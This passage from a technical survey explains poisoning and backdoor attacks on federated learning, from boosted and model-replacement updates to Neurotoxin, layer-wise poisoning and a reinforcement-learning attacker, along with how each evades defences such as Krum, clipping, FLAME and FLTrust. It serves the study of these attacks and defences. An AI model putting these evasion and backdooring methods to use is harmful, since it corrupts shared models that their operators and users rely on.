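The malicious client trains on the sandal with the false label and obtains a change δ. The server would multiply δ by the client's weight in the average, α, so the client sends λδ instead, with λ = 1/α. With ten equally weighted clients, λ is 10. Bhagoji and colleagues call this explicit boosting. The calculation ignores the other clients' updates, but the shared model still gave the false answer with a confidence of 0.63 in round 2 and 0.99 in round 4. It also learned to classify the other images well. When the client only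 poisoned its data, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in its training set did not change the shared model's answer, because the server's averaging diluted their effect.

A server that can see individual updates could add each one to the current model and measure the accuracy of the result. The boosted update failed this test in every round, even when the server tolerated a drop of 10 per cent. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker minimise a sum of three terms:

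λL(chosen inputs) + L(own clean data) + ρ‖δ − δ̄‖,

where L is the training loss, δ̄ is the average honest update of the previous round, and ρ sets how much resemblance to it matters. Only the first term receives the boost. This version passed the accuracy test in 10 of 15 rounds. A further version, which alternates between the chosen error and the two concealment terms and spends more steps on concealment, passed in almost all of them.

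The attacker needed less boosting against robust aggregation. Krum applies the update it selects without averaging it with the others, so a boosting factor of 2 was enough, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, an unboosted update produced the error with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. All ten clients took part in every round of these tests, which helps the attacker. When the server drew 10 of 100 clients, the error disappeared in some of the rounds that did not include the malicious client.

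### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, scale the whole update, so that the attacker's model takes the place of the shared one in a single round. The attacker starts from the current model wₜ and trains a backdoored model x on batches that mix clean and backdoor examples, for instance 20 backdoor images in a batch of 64. The clean examples preserve main-task accuracy, and a low learning rate keeps x close to wₜ. The attacker then solves the averaging formula for the update that turns the next shared model into x. With m equally weighted clients and server learning rate η, this is

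g = (m/η)(x − wₜ) − (sum of the honest updates) ≈ (m/η)(x − wₜ).

The approximation uses Blanchard and colleagues' formula for making an average equal a chosen value, but leaves out the honest updates because the attacker cannot know them. This adds little error near convergence, because honest updates then point in different directions and nearly cancel.

In an example with one parameter, ten equally weighted clients and η = 1, the parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.3. The attacker scales the needed change of 0.3 by ten and sends 3.0. If the nine honest changes add up to −0.1, the server adds (3.0 − 0.1)/10 = 0.29, and the parameter becomes 2.29. Without scaling, the attacker would have sent 0.3, and the parameter would have reached only 2.02. Early in training, the nine honest clients might each send a change of 0.2. The server would then add (3.0 + 1.8)/10 = 0.48, and the parameter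 would overshoot the target, reaching 2.48.

Bhagoji and colleagues argued that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that the effect of explicit boosting fades quickly, so an attacker using it has to take part in every round.

In the original paper the factor is n/η, where n is the total number of clients in the system, because the server divides by n rather than by the number of clients selected each round. The factor was 100 in both of the paper's main experiments. An attacker who does not know the factor can try a larger value each round and measure the backdoor accuracy.

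In the first experiment, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they had a certain feature: green paint, a racing stripe, or a striped wall behind them. One malicious client, selected in a single round, immediately raised accuracy on this task to almost 100 per cent without reducing main-task accuracy. A pixel trigger also worked, but the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to train the backdoored model. Without them, the model labelled most images as birds. An honest client in the simulation trained on 640 images, so the attacker would need about thirty times as much data.

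In the second experiment, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word predictor, and the attacker wanted it to complete sentences such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word, here "delicious". Eight malicious clients were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent over 100 rounds, while data poisoning needed at least fifty times as many. The length of the update needed depended on how common the words were. The attacker needed an update more than three times as long to make the model follow the very common "is" with the rare "palatable" as to make it follow "tastes" with "delicious".

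A server can easily spot or shorten an update that is 100 times its natural length. If the server accepts nothing longer than S, the attacker can scale its update by S/‖x − wₜ‖ instead. To evade subtler filters, the attacker can add a penalty for looking abnormal to its training loss. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, but clipping combined with noise made the attack much harder. With 1,000 clients in a round, the attacker had to control at least 50 of them, and five of its ten trigger sentences required longer updates than the clipping threshold allowed.

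### Splitting the trigger among clients

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Chulin Xie and three co-authors published in 2020, splits the trigger pattern among malicious clients. Each client trains on images that carry one fragment, and the attacker presents the whole pattern once the model is in use. Because no single update contains the complete backdoor, it is harder to trace to any one client. In the original experiments, DBA backdoors also lasted longer than those implanted with an undivided trigger.

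Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, could not reproduce this advantage when the server drew clients at random. In the original experiments the server drew all the attackers together at fixed intervals. With random selection, the fragments arrived in different rounds and did not reinforce one another. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, DBA reached a backdoor accuracy of 38 per cent, against 58 per cent for an undivided trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, it reached 0.2 per cent, against 65 per cent for the undivided trigger. DBA improved when the attackers took part simultaneously, but an attacker cannot arrange that if the server chooses at random.

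### Rare inputs and projected updates

Sun and colleagues had found that clipping and a little noise largely stopped model replacement. In response, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, changed the attack's inputs and its training.

The attacker picks inputs that the model would normally get right but that rarely occur in the clients' data. Wang and colleagues call these edge cases and define them as inputs with a probability of at most some small p. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. Honest clients hold few such examples with correct labels, so their training does little to erase the error. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the edge cases, correctly labelled, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. The error seldom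 occurs, however, because it is confined to rare inputs, and this limits the attack's reach.

The second change, projected gradient descent, keeps the update short during training. The attacker trains towards its goal and periodically pulls the local model back into a ball of radius δ around the current shared model. If δ is no larger than the server's threshold, the server's clipping has no effect on the update. The attacker finds the best backdoor available within the permitted length, whereas a server that clips a long update shortens it without changing its direction, which may remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also combined projection with model replacement, so that the update still fits inside the ball after scaling.

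Even with projection, clipping limits how far an attacker can move the shared model each round. Suppose the server clips updates to length 3 and averages ten of them. A single malicious client can move the model by at most 0.3 per round. If the nearest backdoored model is 1.5 away, an attacker could reach it in one round without clipping by sending an update of length 15, but clipping forces the attacker to take at least five rounds, and more if honest clients undo some of its progress.

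With an attack every tenth round and careful tuning of δ, the projected attacks overcame all five defences that Wang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages the several updates with the best Krum scores), the geometric median and weak noise. Simple data poisoning with the same rare images got past clipping and the geometric median, but not reliably past Krum or Multi-Krum. Because Krum excludes unusual updates, it also excludes honest clients with unusual data. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of them.

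Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much an attacker has to change a network's weights. If perturbations of size ε to r chosen inputs can fool the network, then a change of size at most ε√r/ρ to one layer's weights plants the same errors permanently and keeps the answers on a given set of clean inputs intact, where ρ measures how distinct the inputs are at that layer. More chosen errors require a larger change, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen when they planted ten backdoors at once. The proof requires the layer to be at least as wide as the total number of inputs, including the clean ones, so it covers small sets of examples, not a whole training set. It also shows that such weights exist, but not that a client's training will find them.

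### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. In a simplified case, the backdoor depends on one parameter that the attacker has raised. If honest training also changes that parameter, a later update will probably lower it again. In practice, a few parameters account for most of the norm of the honest clients' aggregated update, and the rest hardly change.

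Neurotoxin adds one step to an existing backdoor attack. The attacker uses the previous round's aggregate to find the k per cent of parameters that changed most. At every step of its training, it sets the gradient for these parameters to zero, so the backdoor is learned only in the others. A k of about 1 per cent works well, but a much larger k makes the backdoor too hard to learn. The attacker uses the previous round to guess which parameters honest clients will change most next, whereas the later attack Anticipate simulates their future training.

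Zhang and colleagues measured lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack during which backdoor accuracy stays above 50 per cent. In all their tests, the server clipped updates as tightly as it could without slowing ordinary training. On a Reddit next-word predictor, Neurotoxin raised the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67. When the trigger was a single common word, which honest clients overwrite constantly, Neurotoxin raised it from 32 to 122. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, malicious clients sent only 150 of 300,000 updates, and the lifespan still rose from 56 to 154. Noise added by the server shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan proportionally more than the ordinary attack's, from 70 to 41 compared with 17 to 13 in one test. The noise reaches all parameters equally, including those that honest clients leave alone.

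Later tests were less favourable to Neurotoxin. Dao and colleagues found that its benefit depends on the malicious clients sharing one dataset. When each has its own, their updates point in different directions and together spread into parameters that honest clients use. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a test in which malicious clients left after 400 rounds and the server used FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and discards outliers. Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually faded, whereas a backdoor whose trigger was optimised during the attack remained.

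### A few influential layers

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, noticed that a backdoor may depend on a small part of the network. In a five-layer image classifier, they replaced the layers of a backdoored model one at a time with those of a clean model. The backdoor stopped working only when they replaced one fully connected layer near the output. Copying the backdoored version of that layer alone into the clean model created the backdoor there.

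Their layer-wise poisoning attack (LP Attack) turns this into a procedure that a malicious client can run on its own data.

1. The client trains a clean model from the current shared model, then trains a copy of it on triggered data.
2. It puts each clean layer into the backdoored model in turn and ranks the layers by how far backdoor accuracy falls.
3. It copies backdoored layers into the clean model in that order, until backdoor accuracy reaches a set fraction of the backdoored model's.
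4. It submits a model with these layers poisoned and all others equal to the average of the malicious clients' clean models.

Before submitting its crafted model, the client tests it on a simulation of the server's filter, using the malicious clients' clean models in place of honest clients' models. If the simulated filter rejects the crafted model, the client poisons fewer layers and tries again. This procedure follows fixed rules, whereas later attackers train a policy to choose the layers.

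Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard network, and made 10 of the 100 clients malicious. Multi-Krum and FLAME accepted at least 93 per cent of the attack's updates, but less than 6 per cent of those from ordinary backdoor training or DBA. Both defences accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones, probably because the averaged layers put the crafted model nearer the centre than any real client's model. When data differed between clients, the attack's backdoor accuracy under Multi-Krum averaged 90 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary backdoor training, and main-task accuracy fell by about two points.

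The LP Attack's success also depended on which layers it poisoned. When the attacker poisoned the same number of other layers, FLAME still accepted 98.5 per cent of the updates, but backdoor accuracy fell from 90 to 46 per cent on the ResNet18 network and from 84 to 3 per cent on VGG19. Against FLTrust, which uses root data to judge updates, the LP Attack did no better than ordinary backdoor training on either network, and its results varied widely between runs. Zhuang and colleagues concede that the attack may not tolerate large scaling factors under strict distance-based defences. It therefore has to build the backdoor over many rounds.

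Both attacks and defences have since used the method. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) bases another attack on the same substitution test. In the defence *FedSurrogate* (2026), the server compares clients on the critical layers only. If it flags a client, it replaces those layers with the ones from the most similar trusted client and keeps the rest of the flagged client's update.

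### Speed against survival

Dao and colleagues tested fast and slow attacks under the same conditions. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. In the fast attack, malicious clients took part in one round and scaled their updates to replace the model. In the slow attack, they poisoned part of their data whenever the server drew them during 300 rounds, and did not scale their updates. The attackers did not know the aggregation rule. The table shows backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a fixed pixel trigger, in per cent and averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. It also shows the lifespan of the slow attack over 300 further rounds of honest training.

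| Aggregation rule | One round, scaled | Many rounds, unscaled | Lifespan of the unscaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 127 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 20 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 6 |
| Geometric median | 23.3 | 81.0 | 70 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 0 |

Clipping completely stopped the large-update attack, which had been nearly perfect under plain averaging, but barely hindered the slow one. The trimmed mean and the geometric median also did far better against the large update than against the small ones. Krum did worse against the large updates, because they resembled one another and Krum treated the cluster as the honest group. On FEMNIST, however, Krum stopped both versions. The expected trade-off between size and detection therefore holds for most of these rules, but an attacker who does not know which rule is in use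 cannot rely on it.

The lifespans need some caution because they also depend on the server's learning rate. A high rate gives each update more weight, so poisoned updates plant a backdoor faster and later clean updates remove it faster. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took hold slowly and lasted longer. Dao and colleagues used 0.1 for the defences that have such a setting, so some of the differences between rows may come from the learning rate and not the aggregation rule. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds, when honest updates are large and point the same way, soon disappeared, while those planted near convergence lasted much longer.

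Some recent attacks return to poisoning data instead of crafting model updates. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that crafted updates are resource-intensive and easy to detect, and instead uses a generator to produce images of one class labelled as another. The attack lowers main-task accuracy by up to 8.87 per cent. A drop that large would not count as stealthy under *STAIN-FL* (2026), which requires a drop of less than 5 per cent.

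The most durable backdoors in Dao and colleagues' tests came from A3FL and IBA, two attacks in which the malicious clients keep adjusting the trigger, rather than the update, to the current shared model. On CIFAR-10 under norm clipping, they reached 90 and 100 per cent backdoor accuracy and stayed above 50 per cent until the test ended. Part of this success may not be due to poisoning, because IBA's trigger already worked up to 60 per cent of the time before the attacker had sent any malicious updates. The trigger imitates features that the model has learned to associate with the target class, and honest training is unlikely to remove those features.

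## How reinforcement learning plans an attack on overall accuracy

In Li and colleagues' *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, the attacker chooses each update for its effect on the loss at the end of the attack, which may be hundreds of rounds away. While the real training is under way, the malicious clients estimate what data the honest clients hold, build a simulator from that estimate, and train a policy in it by reinforcement learning.

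The method grew out of two workshop papers by Shen, Li and Zheng. In *Learning to Attack Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (2020), they trained a policy that let a single malicious client weaken a model's resistance to shifted data. *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) extended the approach to several cooperating clients and to attacks on overall accuracy.

The 2022 version assumes a white-box attacker. A leader does the computing for all the malicious clients, and may be one of them or an outside computer.

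### The attack as a decision process

The server does not draw a malicious client in every round, so Li and colleagues count time in attack steps, the rounds in which it draws at least one. Let w(τ) be the global model at attack step τ, and let the attack last H steps. As before, the state is this model together with the malicious clients in the draw, and the action is the set of updates they send. The transition runs to the next attack step, so it includes any rounds without malicious clients. The reward is the increase in the average loss F over the same stretch:

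r(τ) = F(w(τ+1)) − F(w(τ)).

The reward therefore accounts for the honest clients' repairs. Suppose the malicious updates raise the loss from 0.4 to 0.9, and two rounds without malicious clients then lower it to 0.6. The reward is 0.2, whereas a one-round attacker would count the full 0.5.

There is no discount factor, so the attacker maximises the plain sum of the rewards. In that sum, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

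[F(w(1)) − F(w(0))] + [F(w(2)) − F(w(1))] + … + [F(w(H)) − F(w(H−1))] = F(w(H)) − F(w(0)).

If the loss goes from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 1.1, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.7. They add up to 0.8, which is the final loss minus the initial loss (1.1 − 0.3). The attacker cannot change the initial loss, F(w(0)), so maximising the expected total reward means maximising the expected final loss. A temporary fall in the loss does not lower the total reward if the attacker makes up for it later. The attacker could instead receive a single reward at the end, but a reward at every step gives the learning algorithm much more to learn from.

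This objective doesn't measure how well the model works before the final round. Two of the three authors address this in *Meta Stackelberg Game*. Li and colleagues note there that clients can leave a federated system early and take the current model, so they base each round's reward on the model's current loss. This rewards an attacker for ruining the model early and keeping it ruined, whereas the 2022 reward depends only on the model's final state.

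### When planning beats greed

A toy example shows how an attacker can gain by accepting less damage at first. The model is a point on a line, starting at position 0, and the attack lasts two rounds. The aggregation rule lets the attacker move the point by at most one step per round. For simplicity, the honest clients do nothing.

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
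| Highest final loss from here with one round left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A greedy attacker moves to position −1, where the loss is 1, the highest it can reach in the first round. It can't reach a higher loss from there, so the attack ends at a loss of 1. A planner first moves to position 1, where the loss is only 0.5, and in the second round reaches position 2, where the loss is 3.

The planner finds this route by working backwards to fill in the bottom row of the table, which gives the best result still possible from each position. In the first round, it compares 1, 1 and 3, while the greedy attacker compares 1, 0 and 0.5. With a real neural network, there are far too many possible models to fill in such a table, so the attacker has to estimate the future gain. TD3's two prediction networks make these estimates.

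The example also shows why the discount factor matters. The greedy route gives rewards of 1 and then 0, while the planner's route gives 0.5 and then 2.5. With a discount factor γ, the planner's total is 0.5 + 2.5γ, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above 0.2. An attacker with a γ below 0.2 would choose the greedy route even after working out both.

Planning does not always help. If the loss at −2 were 4, both attackers would go left and end at 4. The benefit depends on the shape of the loss surface and on the honest clients, who in a real system keep pushing the model back towards low loss. The number of malicious clients drawn in each round also affects how far the attacker can move the model.

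### Why the attacker cannot practise on the real system

In model-free learning, an agent learns a policy purely by trial and error, without any prior account of how its surroundings respond. Li and colleagues rule it out for attacks on a live system because it needs too many trials. Against Krum, for example, they trained the policy on 80 simulated training runs of 1,000 rounds each. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reports that a next-word model for the Gboard keyboard needed 3,000 rounds on real phones over five days, or two to three minutes per round. At that pace, 80,000 rounds would take more than four months, long after the server had finished training the keyboard model.

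The attacker also cannot restart the server's training to try different early actions. It cannot observe the true reward either, because F averages the loss over data on other people's devices.

A white-box attacker knows most of what it needs to build a simulator, including how many clients the server selects and what the server does with their updates. But it lacks the honest clients' data, which determine how those clients respond to a damaged model and how large the model's loss is.

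A perfect simulator would need each client's data separately. Li and colleagues instead assume that every simulated honest client draws its examples from a single pool of all clients' data. This loses the differences between clients. If one real client has mostly photos of cats and another mostly photos of ships, their simulated counterparts both draw from the same mix, so their updates agree more than the real ones would. Li and colleagues prove an error bound that covers both this simplification and mistakes in the estimated pool.

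### Estimating the pool from successive models

The malicious clients receive the current global model whenever the server draws them. From two such models they can work out the average gradient that the server applied in between:

ḡ = (w(τ−1) − w(τ)) / (η · n),

where η is the server's learning rate and n the number of rounds between the two models. If a parameter fell from 0.500 to 0.494 over three rounds and η is 0.01, its average gradient was 0.006/0.03 = 0.2. The malicious clients do not attack during this phase, because false updates would distort the gradients from which they are trying to learn.

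Gradient inversion approximately reconstructs the data that produced a gradient. A fully connected layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, shows why this is possible. For each output, the gradient for the weights is x multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the bias is that number. If the weight gradient is (0.10, 0.45) and the bias gradient is 0.5, dividing the first by the second gives the input, (0.2, 0.9). In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that this works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, provided the bias gradient is not zero. But when a gradient averages over many images, the same division gives only a weighted blend of them.

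Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, for which there is no such shortcut, so Geiping and colleagues search for the image instead. Li and colleagues adapt their method. The leader starts with a batch of random images and random labels, computes the gradient that these would produce in the current model, and adjusts them step by step to minimise

1 − cos(gradient of the invented batch, ḡ) + β · TV,

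where TV, the total variation, is the average over the batch of how much neighbouring pixels differ, and β sets its weight. The TV term favours smooth images over speckled ones. The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues chose it because the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while the direction carries the information about the images.

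The reconstructed images resemble digits or clothes but contain noise, so the leader trains a denoising autoencoder, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones. It makes the training pairs by adding random noise to the malicious clients' own images, of which they share 200 in the MNIST experiments. The estimated pool consists of the cleaned reconstructions and the malicious clients' own data. In the main experiments, this phase lasts 100 rounds and adds 32 images per round. If the server selects no malicious client in a round, the leader reuses the latest gradient with a new random start, which produces different images.

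Recovering images is harder for the leader than for the attacker Geiping and colleagues considered. Their attacker is the server, which receives each client's gradient separately, and even so it recovered only some of the images when a client averaged over 100 of them. A malicious client receives only the aggregate. With ten clients per round and 128 images per client, a gradient under plain averaging mixes up to 1,280 images, and a robust rule may discard some of the honest updates.

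More recently, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested gradient inversion on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They concluded that even the server is unlikely to reconstruct the data in configurations tuned for performance, including when the gradient comes from a single image. This conclusion does not cover attackers with learned knowledge of what the clients' data look like. They point out that a server may not have such knowledge, but a malicious client usually does, because it holds data for the same task.

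An attack on accuracy needs less precise gradient inversion than an attack on privacy does. Taken together, the reconstructed images only need to make simulated clients behave roughly like real ones, even if no particular person's photograph is recognisable. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and a larger network, reconstruction took too long on their hardware, so they trained the policy on the malicious clients' local images alone. This still produced a stronger attack than the one-round methods, so gradient inversion helps the attack but is not essential to it.

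Making the estimate delays the attack, which matters most in short training runs. In the 2021 workshop paper, Shen and colleagues simulated runs of 100 rounds with ten malicious clients. When the clients shared the models they received, their estimate settled after six rounds. Without sharing, the estimate took 54 rounds to settle, and only 16 rounds remained for the attack once the policy was ready.

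### Training in the simulator

Each simulated run starts from the first global model that the malicious clients received from the real server. Each round then proceeds as follows.

1. The leader draws clients at random, at the real subsampling rate, and counts the malicious ones among them.
2. For each honest client in the draw, it picks a batch of examples from the estimated pool and computes the gradient.
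3. The policy receives the current state and outputs an action, from which the leader computes the malicious update.
4. The leader applies the server's aggregation rule and learning rate to obtain the next model.
5. It measures the loss on the estimated pool before and after, and the difference provides the reward.

The learning algorithm, TD3 in most of the experiments, uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the policy. All malicious clients share one policy, which keeps training manageable but prevents them from dividing the work among themselves.

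The phases overlap. In the main experiments, policy training runs from the first real round to round 400. It starts with only the malicious clients' own data, and the data pool improves as reconstructions arrive. The attack begins in round 100 with the latest policy, and the malicious clients switch to newer versions as the leader produces them. This schedule is possible because a simulated round takes a fraction of a second, while a real server waits minutes for its clients.

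### Reducing millions of numbers to a few

The problem as defined so far is too large to solve. Even the Gboard model in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, which is small for a neural network, has about 1.4 million parameters. The state would contain that many numbers, and the policy would have to output as many for each malicious update. Reinforcement learning finds good actions by trying variations, and almost every variation in a space that large is useless.

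Li and colleagues reduce the state to the parameters of the network's last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients in the draw. They choose this layer because it feeds the output layer and so carries much of the information about the features relevant to the answer. The state does not need to identify the malicious clients, because they all follow the same policy and the server does not track individual clients. The simulator still runs the complete model, but the policy receives only the reduced state, so it cannot distinguish two models with the same last hidden layer, even if they require different attacks.

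The action is harder to compress. Shen and colleagues had used a single number between −1 and 1, by which each malicious client multiplied its own honest gradient, with some rescaling to get past filters. This lets an attacker slow or reverse training, but each malicious update can only point in the same direction as the client's honest gradient or the opposite one. Li and colleagues also tried changing only the last hidden layer. That worked against Krum and the median, but less well when the server clipped updates before taking the median.

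Their solution is to have an ordinary optimisation method find the direction of the update, and to use the policy only to steer it. The search starts at the current model w and looks for a nearby model v that is worse. It does this by gradient ascent, which is normal training with the sign reversed, so each small step raises the following quantity:

L(v) = (1 − λ) · F(v) + λ · cos(w − v, g),

where F is the loss on the estimated pool and g is the gradient that an average honest client would send. The first term rewards damage. The second rewards a malicious update that points in the same direction as an honest one, and so makes the update harder to filter out. After E steps the search stops at some model v, and each malicious client sends

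γ · (w − v).

The server subtracts what it receives, so this pulls the global model from w towards v. The policy chooses only three numbers per round: the scale γ (not the discount factor), the number of search steps E, and the weight λ given to resembling honest updates.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, w, with a value of 2.0, and the search ends at 2.3. With a scale of 5, each malicious client sends −1.5. If two of ten clients are malicious and the server uses plain averaging with a learning rate of 0.01, their contribution raises w by 0.01 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.003. This is one hundredth of the distance to the target, so the attack needs many rounds even with magnified updates.

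The policy has to balance damage against disguise when it sets the three numbers. A larger scale moves the model further if the update is accepted, but a rule such as Krum may reject it. A longer search can reach models with much higher loss, but the resulting direction may look less like honest training. More weight on resemblance improves the disguise but weakens the attack. The right balance depends on how damaged the model already is and how many malicious clients are sampled, and the policy, unlike a fixed rule, can adjust it from round to round.

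In each experiment, Li and colleagues let the policy choose only two of the three numbers. Against Krum, the geometric median and the clipped median, they set λ to zero, so the search optimized only for damage, and the policy chose the scale and the number of steps. Against FLTrust, the policy chose the number of steps and λ, because the server rescales every update and the scale would have no effect.

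FLTrust ignores any update that points away from the server's own, so malicious updates must also be disguised differently. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the root data does better to search for an update that raises the loss on the estimated pool while lowering the loss on the root data. This update agrees with the server's, but it makes the model memorise the root examples and perform worse on other data. The attack requires access to the root data, which the server's operator has good reason to keep private.

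This compression limits what the policy can plan. The search is greedy, since each step goes uphill from where the last one stopped. In the toy example, a planner chose to go right although the loss to the left was higher. A policy that controls only scale, steps and resemblance cannot directly pick a direction like that, so it plans only how hard to push and how far to search. Li and colleagues measured the difference on an artificial task with a network of 28 parameters, small enough for the policy to choose every number in the update. Against the clipped median, the two-number version lowered accuracy from 100 to 88 per cent, hardly better than the one-round attack LMP, while the uncompressed version lowered it to 69 per cent, the worst possible result in that setting. Against FLTrust, the two-number version did no damage, and the uncompressed one again lowered accuracy to 69 per cent.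 For large networks, results for the compressed attack may therefore understate the damage a planner with more computing power could do.

### Carrying out the attack

Once the attack has begun, the malicious clients drawn in each round notify one another so they all know how many there are. They feed this number and the last hidden layer of the model they have just received into the policy, run the search with the values it returns, and all send the same crafted update. The search occasionally produces invalid numbers, which a server would notice at once, so the clients then halve the scale and take one fewer search step.

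The search uses data that also come from the estimated pool, and it takes a few seconds in a round that lasts a minute or more. The policy does not need the honest updates that full-knowledge LMP and inner product manipulation require, because it was trained on many simulated rounds in which similar honest clients responded to a similar model.

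## What the learned attack on accuracy achieved, and what its theorem shows

Li and colleagues tested their attack over 1,000 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten drawn per round. They compared it with three one-round attacks: LMP, IPM, and a version of explicit boosting they adapted to untargeted damage. The one-round attacks started in the first round, while the learned attack started only in round 100. LMP and IPM also had access to the honest clients' current updates.

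The comparison favoured the learned attack in other ways. Li and colleagues gave IPM a default multiplier of 5, which makes its updates long. Krum rejects long updates, and Xie and colleagues had defeated Krum with multipliers of up to 1. The comparison also left out *A Little Is Enough* and the min-max and min-sum attacks.

### Damage under four defences

On MNIST with Krum, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, soon after round 100. This happened whether or not all clients drew their images from the same distribution. To make the clients' data differ, Li and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups, one per digit, and assigned each image to the group for its digit with probability q. At q = 0.1, every group gets the same mix of digits. When the clients' data differed, the default was q = 0.5, so about half of a client's images showed the same digit.

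The clipped median resisted the learned attack better. The server capped the length of every update at 2 before taking the coordinate-wise median, and the attack lowered accuracy to around 50 per cent on average. In one run the server drew five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. When five malicious values all lie on the same side of the honest ones, one of the two middle values that the median averages is malicious. Accuracy soon recovered under the one-round attacks, but stayed low under the learned attack. The server draws at least five malicious clients only about once in 40 rounds, so an attacker gains a lot by making the damage last until the next such draw.

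Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their long-term objective, since all the other attacks are myopic. Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because the learned attack can also search harder for a bad model. Explicit boosting comes closest to a fair comparison, but it took a fixed five steps to increase the loss and multiplied the result by 5, whereas the policy for the clipped median could choose up to 50 steps and a scale of up to 10. No experiment included a policy with the same choices trained to maximise the damage of a single round, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from planning. Under the geometric median, LMP eventually lowered accuracy on MNIST about as far as the learned attack did, but took much longer.

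The results on other datasets were similar. Under Krum, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and about 2 per cent on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes. Both figures again match random guessing. On CIFAR-10, attackers who had only 500 images of their own and reconstructed none reduced accuracy to about 9.5 per cent. The clipped median preserved more accuracy than Krum, but the learned attack again did more damage than the other attacks. It also remained the most damaging attack on MNIST when the server added a little random noise to the models it sent out, which made the reconstructed images worse.

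FLTrust gave the best protection when the attacker did not know the server's root data, which in this test was 100 examples from EMNIST. With the 47 classes evenly represented and the examples secret, every attack had little effect. An attacker who knew the examples lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent. When Li and colleagues biased the root data so that 30 per cent came from one class, the learned attack did significant damage even if the attacker did not know the data, though its results were unstable. A server that uses FLTrust therefore needs root data that is both secret and representative, which is not easy with about two examples per class.

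### Fewer attackers and less data

Li and colleagues found that their learned attack still worked on MNIST when only 8 of the 100 clients were malicious, while LMP and IPM did no meaningful damage even with 10. With 7, no attack did much harm. Eight malicious clients supply an average of 0.8 updates per round, and the server selects none of them in about 42 per cent of rounds. With 7, the average is 0.7 and the server selects none in about 47 per cent of rounds. These conditions are so similar that the threshold may well depend on which clients were randomly selected.

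Reconstructing the honest clients' data made the attack only somewhat stronger. In a test at q = 0.3, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent when the attackers used reconstructed images. When they trained the policy only on their own images, accuracy also collapsed after round 100 but later rose slowly to as much as 20 per cent. A defence that only prevents gradient inversion would therefore leave most of the attack intact. In another test, Li and colleagues gave the attackers 200 unlabelled images to train the denoising network and made them rely on reconstruction for everything else, and the attack still did more damage than the one-round attacks.

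Policy quality varied more. At q = 0.1 and q = 0.5, runs with different random seeds produced policies of very different strength, although the worst of them did more damage than the best one-round attack. In the simulator, longer training usually raised the final loss, but not steadily. The attackers always switched to the latest policy, even if an earlier one had been better. Li and colleagues suggest using a separate simulated environment to pick the best policy, which would take the attacker more computing time.

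### The cost of choosing only two numbers

In the 28-parameter test under the clipped median, Li and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 89.04 per cent under LMP, 88.04 under the two-number policy and 68.90 under the policy that controlled the whole update. Both policies saw the full model, so they differed only in their actions. The lowest figure is presumably the accuracy of a model that puts every point in the larger of the two classes.

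Full control was practical for the attacker here because the network was so small. The policy needed only eight simulated training runs, which fit into the first ten real rounds. ResNet18, the network used for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters, and nobody knows how much damage an uncompressed policy would do to it.

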